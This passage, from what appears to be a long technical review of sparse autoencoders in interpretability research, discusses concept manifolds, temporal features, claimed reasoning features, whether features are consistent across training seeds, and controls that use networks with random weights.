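Sparsemax projects $v$ onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Here $\lambda$ is a learned scale, not a penalty weight. If an input's squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, then $\lambda = 1$ gives the code (0.65, 0.35, 0) and $\lambda = 4$ gives (1, 0, 0). A feature fires only when its prototype is about as close to the input as those of the other active features, and the number of active features can differ between inputs.

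SpaDE had features with an F1 of 1 for both the near and the far clusters. In the second experiment, with one choice of settings, the number of active features almost exactly matched each cluster's number of dimensions.

The results on real activations were similar. In a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE had a perfect detector for each part of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. On the image model DINOv2, with ten classes of images and 200 features per SAE, SpaDE had the best detectors for every class and perfect ones for four: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

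SpaDE is built on its own assumption, that Euclidean distance separates concepts. All four experiments used concepts that exclude one another, such as a fish and a petrol pump. Distance suits those well, but it is less suitable when concepts add together. In the plane from the first section, a sentence about a cat lies at (3, 0) and a French sentence about a cat at (3, 4), so they are 4 apart. A sentence with neither property lies at (0, 0), only 3 from the first. If a feature that fires near (3, 0) had a wider range, it would therefore include the sentence without a cat before the French one about a cat. Hindupur's team don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general, and they warn that it can learn overly specialised features when its codes are too sparse.

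### When a concept is a curve

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, three dictionary directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the circle can reproduce every day with at most two active features and an L1 norm between 1 and 2. A dictionary with one direction per day needs only one active feature and an L1 norm of 1. Both L0 and L1 penalties therefore favour seven separate features if the dictionary has room for them. Each feature is easy to label, but the code for Sunday is as different from the code for Monday as it is from the code for Thursday.

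Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE allows no more active features than a curve or surface has dimensions, it must use different features for some neighbouring points to keep the error low.

Researchers call such curves and surfaces concept manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three things that an SAE can do with one:

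- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features fires on every point, and their strengths give the position.
- **Shattering:** different features cover different stretches, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features cover the manifold, and no small group accounts for all of it.

In the first experiment, TopK SAEs were trained on synthetic data made of circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and four other shapes, with 48 objects in all, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with more, they diluted them. The paper's theorem on when capture is possible requires the same bound on coherence as the recovery results for single directions.

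In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, activations traced smooth curves or surfaces when only the day, the temperature, the colour or a person's age varied in a fixed sentence. Moving an activation from the average for one day towards the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so this geometry affects what the model does.

Bhalla's team trained five types of SAE on this layer (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving until the number of features was well above the manifold's number of dimensions. No type captured the manifolds compactly, and on average they diluted them.

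When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. When the inputs were days of the week, individual features specialised in single days. These features fired in regions with the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues predict, wedges for TopK and flat boundaries for L1, so in this case the outline of a feature came from the encoder.

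### Putting the pieces back together

The SAEs still reconstruct these manifolds fairly well, so the information is present but scattered. To reassemble it, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features fire together. They write $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fit the model

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i c_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

which physicists know as the Ising model. The $c_i$ account for how often each feature fires. A positive $A_{ij}$ means that two features tend to fire together once the model has accounted for all the others, and a negative one means that they exclude each other. Features that capture a manifold have positive links. Features that shatter it have negative ones, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" rarely fire at once. Dilution gives a mixture. Strong links of either sign therefore suggest that features belong to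 the same manifold.

Bhalla's team compared Ising links with four other ways of grouping features, using the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most cleanly. Cosine similarity between the directions, which earlier work had used, separated them less cleanly. The test used only nine features, but the method also worked without labels on a whole BatchTopK SAE. There it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one nobody had been looking for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

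Many features respond to parts of several manifolds, so the groups are not clearly separated. Bhalla's team therefore regard regrouping as a workaround until there are methods for finding manifolds directly.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the dictionary into blocks of a few directions and counting active blocks instead of active directions. For example, a block for the days of the week would be on or off, and two coefficients inside it would encode which day. The corresponding prior is that of an L0 penalty, applied to whole blocks.

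On synthetic sums of manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for the features of a TopK SAE. On the image model DINOv3, Fel's team found that blocks had shorter description lengths than single directions, mainly because identifying the active ones takes fewer bits. Identifying 30 active directions out of 30,000 takes about 338 bits. If the same directions form 10,000 blocks of three, identifying ten active blocks takes about 111 bits. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

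Fel's team also re-examined a well-known set of neurons in the image model InceptionV1, each of which detects curves at a narrow range of orientations. SAE features divide the orientations in the same way but into more pieces, while a single block covered all 360 degrees. The team calls the many SAE features an artifact of the method. That seems right for the extra pieces, but the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations, so the division itself doesn't come from the SAE.

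A single block can hold a whole concept, but *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training can still spread the concept over several blocks.

### Treating each word as if it stood alone

The examples so far concern the shape of a single activation, but a text produces a sequence of them. Standard SAEs assume that the codes along this sequence are independent. Lubana and colleagues found that earlier tokens account for much of each activation, and they built a method with a different assumption, Temporal Feature Analysis.

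The method splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, with no limit on the number of active features. A TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the remainder, which is the novel part and the only one that has to be sparse. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

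The two methods nevertheless find different structure. Lubana's team separated the activations along a text into slowly and quickly changing components, then measured how similar each method's codes were to both, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Novel part | Predictable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow component | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast component | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

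In stories, the predictable codes grouped tokens by event, while SAE codes mostly grouped repetitions of the same word, such as "and". In sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the relations between words in the predictable codes matched the correct reading, while those in the SAE codes matched the misleading one.

Some of this smoothness would appear whatever the model does, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and averages over that context will be similar. An experiment with interventions is therefore more convincing. Lubana's team assigned everyday words to the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma a random walk of 500 steps as text. The model learned from this text which words could follow which. The team then replaced the predictable code of the last token with that of another node. For four of the nine nodes, the model's next prediction changed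 as the graph required. Edits to the other codes never had this effect.

Temporal Feature Analysis has its own prior, that the novel parts are independent of one another, and the method doesn't suit every layer. About four fifths of the way through a Llama model, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana's team suggest that models discard context near the output, where they have to predict a single next token. If so, the prior of an ordinary SAE may be about right for late layers but wrong for middle ones.

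### Features for reasoning

Several research groups have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. They usually look for features that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity makes this search likely to find features that don't represent reasoning.

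Their argument starts with a simple model of an activation during reasoning:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that reliably accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over $k - 1$ further directions, and has an expected squared length of 1. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains every one of them. Ma's team prove that the squared length of the varied part that survives an L1 penalty is on average at most

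$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

When $a = b = 1$, the cue and the varied part start out equally large. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty again acts as soft thresholding and shrinks every coefficient toward zero by up to 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the varied part is spread over 25 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.2, and it keeps 15%. If it is spread over 100 directions, they are typically about 0.1, and it keeps only 1%, so the code contains almost nothing but the cue.

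The proof applies to anything spread thinly over many directions, not just reasoning, and Ma's team prove a similar result for TopK. They call the model stylised and use it as a reason to run tests, since it can't show that real reasoning has this form.

The tests covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Gemma 3 models and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. For each combination, Ma's team took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features then fired significantly more.

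That range includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66% in the 14 main combinations. Still, a feature that responds to three words inserted into a web page is a poor candidate for a reasoning feature.

Ma's team tested 248 of the features that had passed. The language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature responded to, then looked for two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that activated the feature to at least half its maximum, and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. This process ran for up to ten rounds per feature. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

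The count of zero is striking, but an adversary with ten attempts could probably find exceptions to many features that researchers regard as sound. The count would be easier to judge if compared with the pass rate for features with simple meanings, such as a feature for cats.

In a small experiment, Ma's team strengthened three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B while it answered difficult questions. None of them helped, and accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. These results are evidence against the idea that a single feature represents reasoning. As Ma's team say, many features might still represent it jointly, or the model might represent it nonlinearly.

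### How many concepts are single directions?

A single direction is enough to represent many concepts. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a central finding of the field that models represent many high-level properties approximately linearly, although refusal and truthfulness may take several dimensions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* uses a method that can represent curved structure, and reports that dominant concepts in language models are often close to linear, while the geometry around them is not.

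*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. If a concept is a single direction, a small change in its strength moves the activation along that direction. If a concept is instead a circle around the origin, a small change moves the activation at right angles to its position vector. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can vary locally should therefore keep its linear parts and remove the circular ones.

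Mackey's team checked this on a small network that does two jobs, adding numbers on a circle and reproducing a sparse list of inputs. When they kept only the linear part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. Keeping only the rest had the opposite effect.

They then tested three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, measuring how easily they could read the right intermediate answers from each part. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the linear part alone gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six sets of questions, and equally good ones on the sixth. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, it did at least as well as the whole activation on four sets. The main exception was arithmetic, where the curved part gave better readings than the whole activation in OLMo, and each part alone did worse than the two together in Llama. The split is only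 approximate, because shapes other than circles can remain partly in the linear part.

Even where a manifold exists, the model may not use its curvature. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that a Qwen model represents numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single straight direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by contrast, a model deciding where to break a line represents the character count on a curve and transforms that curve as part of the computation. Ordinary features can sometimes describe the same computation, but only in many small pieces. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) suggests that a straight line is enough to order numbers, while the remaining dimensions help the model tell individual numbers apart, which could reconcile the two results.

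None of these experiments measured what share of a model's concepts are curved, so it is hard to say how often an SAE's assumptions about shape matter. The clearest failures involve synthetic clusters and a short list of familiar examples, such as days, years, colours and numbers. There is some evidence of a wider problem for images. Fel and colleagues found that the best single block detected ImageNet classes better than the best single SAE feature at every sparsity level they tried, although a block has several coefficients and a feature has only one.

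How much this matters in practice also depends on what the researcher wants to do. If seven features together represent the days of the week, a researcher who feeds the whole code into a classifier loses little. The problem is greater for someone who wants to monitor or change a behaviour using a single feature, as published work on reasoning has done.

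## Whether separate training runs find the same features

Anyone monitoring a behaviour with a single feature also needs to know that the feature would reappear if the SAE were retrained. Training starts from random weights, generated from a seed that is unrelated to the network under study. If two runs that differ only in their seed learn different dictionaries, at most one dictionary can be the full list of true features.

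### Comparing two dictionaries

Feature 17 in one SAE has no reason to correspond to feature 17 in another, so a comparison has to pair the features up first. Most researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignment, to find the pairing with the highest average similarity. For two dictionaries of $n$ directions of length 1, that average is

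$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a version with absolute values and argue that every SAE paper should report it.

Another option is to count the features that have a match with cosine similarity above some threshold, usually 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never come that close, so chance matches are rare. But the threshold is lenient, because it allows matches between directions up to about 46 degrees apart. For example, the merged "labrador and dog" direction has a similarity of 0.707 with both the pure "labrador" direction and the pure "dog" direction, so it would count as a match for either.

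Two features can also point in the same direction but fire on different inputs, as they did in Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on synthetic data. Researchers check for this by correlating the coefficients of matched features across many inputs.

### How many features recur

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds and found that training was robust to the choice of seed. The SAEs in this early work were fairly small, though, and used ReLU encoders.

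In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that many features differ between training runs. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched those of the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

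Some of the unmatched features look sensible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. So a single SAE can miss features that people would consider meaningful, and a good explanation doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another training run.

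Paulo and Belrose also found that L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this with a measure for individual features. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and computed, for each feature, the share of other runs that contained a match above 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. These are some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 features:

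| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

L1's worse reconstruction at a given sparsity can't fully explain its stability, because an L1 SAE with 91 active features explains about the same variance as a TopK SAE with 32 and still has far fewer unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit on active features causes the instability, since TopK and BatchTopK behave almost identically. However, their matching rule lets several features share one match, so duplicate features could raise the L1 scores, and Choi and colleagues found many duplicate directions in ReLU SAEs.

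Song and colleagues report the opposite ranking. They used the most consistent settings they could find for each type of SAE. On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK reached the highest average similarity, about 0.80 for TopK, and L1 did worse. Their L1 SAEs had more features that hardly ever fire, which may explain the lower score, because these features get little training but count fully in the average. The L1 dictionaries from the refitting experiment fit this explanation. Their similarity across seeds was low on Pythia, where most directions were dead, and high on CLIP, where none were. L1 therefore seems to give repeatable features as long as it doesn't cause them to stop firing.

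### Rare features and shared subspaces

Features that fire often recur more reliably across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in other runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones and tend to respond to surface patterns in the text. Automatic explanations mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

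More training may not remove all unstable features. With 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable, and this share had leveled off. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs mostly lie in a shared subspace, which suggests that they are not just noise.

An experiment on synthetic data shows how separate training runs can find different features. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. As the recovery theorems imply, codes within a plane are unique only when they have one active feature. Each run can therefore learn different axes for the plane and reconstruct the data about equally well. The same could happen with a concept that occupies a circle, such as the days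 of the week.

A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may therefore still describe part of something real. It is unclear how often this happens in GPT-2, because the shared subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, which is too large to narrow the possibilities much.

### The case against canonical units

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that the sets of features SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

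"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller SAEs miss information by adding features to them from larger ones and measuring the change in reconstruction error. The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and had between 768 and 98,304 features. If a feature from the larger SAE resembled nothing in the smaller one, adding it usually lowered the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 such features when compared with the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". If a feature did resemble something in the smaller SAE, adding it usually raised the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice.

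To test whether features are atomic, meaning that they can't be split into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a large dictionary represents a common combination with one direction instead of several.

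The evidence on completeness is hard to dispute, but the evidence on atomicity is weaker because the meta-SAE has its own sparsity limit and explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A network could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie close to those for scientists and Germany, and the meta-SAE would break it down in the same way.

### A theory of atomic features

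Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that true features exist and that SAEs find them. They call the true features atoms. Their single postulate is that every activation is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions of length 1 and at most $K$ of the $M$ coefficients are above zero, with none below. The directions must also satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property: for some $\gamma > 0$, every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries satisfies $\|Av\|_2 \ge \gamma\|v\|_2$. This guarantees each activation a single code with $K$ or fewer active features.

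The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with others that also reconstruct every activation exactly and have the same isometry property. It assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can use fewer than $K$ active features. One with fewer atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$ active features, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary, with its atoms possibly reordered. Older uniqueness results covered only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

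Real SAEs are much smaller than the number of concepts in a language model, and they learn from a particular collection of text. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the frequencies of the atoms in the training data, from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}.$$

In words, an atom must be more common, by a constant factor $C$, than all the atoms beyond the $m$-th combined. The constant depends on how accurate the recovery should be, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common.

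The proof needs some further assumptions:

- The SAE uses the right number of active features, $K$.
- Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible.
- No atom always accompanies another, so that for every pair, each sometimes occurs without the other.

To see why a dictionary that is too small would still learn atoms, suppose trees usually appear next to sidewalks in the data. A single direction for "tree by a sidewalk" saves space. But when a tree appears alone, the code needs another feature to cancel the sidewalk, so it uses as many active features as it would with separate directions.

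The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, the condition covers about $\sqrt{m}$ of a dictionary's $m$ atoms, or 64 of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more in simulations.

### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should appear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs of sizes from 512 to 131,072 on 90 million texts.

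In SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had matches above 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Matching features by how their coefficients correlate gave figures of 60% and 66%. A second test used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across each pair of these SAEs. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.

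These results count against the view that SAE features are arbitrary. They test the theory less severely than they seem to, because the theory predicts only that "many" features persist. If its guarantee covers a few dozen atoms, 5% persistence would have been enough to satisfy it. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since components with similar variances can rotate into one another when the data change slightly.

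### Why general features vanish and return

Hierarchies violate the assumption that each atom sometimes occurs without the other, because a labrador never occurs without a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE has one feature that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, although the features' directions can differ from the true ones.

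This seems to contradict the work on absorption, but the proof allows a child concept to be stronger than its parent. When it is, moving part of the parent's direction into the child's would sometimes require a negative coefficient for the parent, but the codes can't be negative. The guarantee may not hold when the child is never stronger than its parent.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost in a medium-sized dictionary should come back in a larger one. Suppose that every text about a pet mentions either a dog or a cat. What the SAE learns depends on how many directions it can spare for this family:

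| Directions for the family | What they represent | Active for a dog | Does one feature fire for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | 1 | yes |
| 2 | "pet and dog", "pet and cat" | 1 | no |
| 3 | "pet", "dog", "cat" | 2 | yes |

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. The third direction lowers the error only if the ratio of parent to child strength varies.

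As SAEs grew larger, a feature for words that start with "a" covered fewer of them, then most of them again. In an SAE with 512 features, it fired on 96% of the words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 features, the closest feature fired on only 24% and 34%, and the SAE had separate features for "ab" and "ap". With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature fired on 95% and 93%. The direction hardly changed, and in the 2,048-feature SAE it was still 0.92 times the final "a" direction plus a small amount of "ah". If features were matched only by direction, this one would therefore seem to persist even while it missed most of its words.

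However, the number of active features also increased with dictionary size. The four smallest sizes used 32, the next three used 64, and the two largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues used 128 active features for the smaller SAEs as well, the dip disappeared.

As the last row of the table shows, a text that involves 30 such families needs 60 active features if parents and children have separate features. With a limit of 32, the SAE has to merge features or leave some out, while with a limit of 128 it can represent them all. The general feature seems to have vanished mainly because of the low limit, not the size of the dictionary. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low a limit makes features mix.

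Sparsity may also explain some of Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 active features at every size, so training strongly favored storing combinations of concepts in the largest ones. If this explanation is right, the Einstein feature reflects that sparsity level more than it reflects SAEs in general.

### Solving for each code

Choi and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more consistent by changing how training finds the codes. Their method, ConSDL, solves for each code instead of using an encoder. It is the full version of the method used in the refitting experiment.

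The first test of ConSDL used synthetic data in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 true features and about 60 active at a time. In some settings all features were equally common, and in others a few were much more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK SAEs did well with 3,072 equally common features, and the average similarity between their directions and the true ones was 0.98. With 12,288 features, the similarity fell to 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. Holding the TopK dictionary fixed and solving for the codes afterwards did not help in the 12,288-feature case.

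Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL training runs with different random seeds on real activations from two image models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between their coefficients was 0.78. These scores were 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six types of SAE, and 2% and 13% higher than the best competitor on each measure. ConSDL's features were more consistent, but they detected known concepts only about as well as those of the best SAEs. All four models are small, and training takes more computation because ConSDL solves for each code.

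There are other ways to get consistent dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs (2025) require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of actual activations. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka idea by giving every feature its own place in the order. On Gemma 2 2B, this made the earliest features more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-copies and kept the features that recurred most. After brief further training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

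### One beer bottle or five features

ConSDL also changes how finely the dictionary divides up concepts. A ReLU SAE trained on CLIP had a feature that fired on beer bottles and related objects. ConSDL had five features with a similarity above 0.7 to that one, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. These five often fired on the same images but responded to different parts of them, and their similarity to each other was about 0.5. The average of five such directions would have a similarity of 0.77 to each, so the ReLU feature could be roughly their average.

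ConSDL is more consistent across seeds, which is some evidence that the five finer features are the real ones. On CLIP, it had about 9,000 features that recurred with a similarity above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. But its "golden retriever" feature was less stable when Choi and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger and raised the sparsity level. Six features for details such as fur, tails and muzzles replaced it, each with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. The ReLU and TopK SAEs' versions stayed almost the same, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. By Peng and colleagues' criterion, this makes the broad feature the better candidate for an atom.

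Both descriptions may be accurate at different levels of detail. Dorrell showed that an L1 penalty can also favour a separate direction for each common mixture of features, and ConSDL still uses L1 to select its active features.

### From agreement to truth

If the true dictionary is the only good solution and training always finds it, separate runs must find the same features. But runs can also agree on features that aren't the true ones. For example, computing the principal components of the same data twice gives the same answer, though few researchers would take those components for the network's concepts.

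Across their synthetic settings and methods, Choi and colleagues found that similarity between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with similarity to the true directions. For coefficients, the correlation was 0.99. These figures cover everything from near-total failure to near-perfect recovery, so they show that agreement between runs can distinguish a very bad dictionary from a very good one. They are weaker evidence about smaller differences, such as between 0.75 and 0.84.

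The synthetic data consisted of sparse sums of random directions that occurred independently, which is what the methods assume. When the data had 12,288 equally common features, TopK SAEs recovered almost none of them. Yet on GPT-2, with even larger dictionaries, about half of their features recur in nearly every run, so real activations must differ from the synthetic data in some important way.

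In other synthetic experiments, the similarity between runs differed from their similarity to the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many features as the data contained, its similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each run had several good versions of each true feature, and different runs tended to use different ones. In a test by Wang and colleagues where some features were much more common than others, ordinary TopK SAEs had a similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true features, so the runs must have shared some of their mistakes.

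Training runs that use the same sparsity penalty share a prior, so we would expect them to make the same mistakes. If a single "labrador and dog" feature incurs a lower penalty than two separate features, it does so for every seed, and all runs may learn the merged direction. More seeds would then only make the wrong answer look more certain. Changing the dictionary size or the training text doesn't remove the problem if the penalty and the encoder stay the same.

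Peng and colleagues used TopK for all their SAEs, so we can't tell from their tests whether the persistent features are atoms or directions that TopK reliably picks out from this kind of data. Training L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on the same embeddings, with several seeds each, would show whether the features also persist when the prior changes. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and they suggest repeating the tests on activations from inside a language model.

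## Whether a feature comes from the model, the text or the method

An interpretable feature can come from patterns in the text, from structure the network learned, or from the extraction method. Even a feature that recurs in every training run, under every penalty, might therefore reveal nothing about what the network has learned. For example, a feature might fire on the word "cat". That word is in the text regardless of the network, and any network that gives each word its own vector will pass the pattern on to the SAE.

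Researchers try to separate these sources by removing one at a time:

| What the control removes | How | What it means if interpretable features remain |
|---|---|---|
| The network's learning | Train the SAE on a network with random weights, using the same text | The text and the network's architecture are enough to produce them |
| The link between words and activations | Give each occurrence of a word a new random vector | The network or the method produces them without help from the text |
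| The SAE's learning | Fix the SAE's directions or encoder weights at random values | The method doesn't need to learn that part to produce them |

These controls can't show whether the network uses a feature. For that, researchers have to change the feature inside the network and see what happens to the output.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first two controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on five versions of each network:

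- the trained network
- a network with random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the network as it was before training began
- the trained network with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features, based on text that activated them. Given passages with some tokens marked, it then used each explanation to predict whether the feature fired on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with new random word vectors scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality showed a broadly similar pattern. In the smallest models, however, random networks scored lower than trained ones. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding in *Towards Monosemanticity* that such scores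 can distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A different measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If a share $\pi(v)$ of it falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v),$$

which is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token and $\log n$ for one that fires equally on $n$ tokens. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain, which is probably why they score so well. High entropy isn't a sign of quality by itself, however, because it was also high when the word vectors were pure noise.

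Agreement between training runs also distinguishes trained networks from those with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still score highly. SAEs in the board-game experiments also scored much lower on networks with random weights, probably because simple patterns in a list of moves reveal little about the board.

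### Why random networks have readable features

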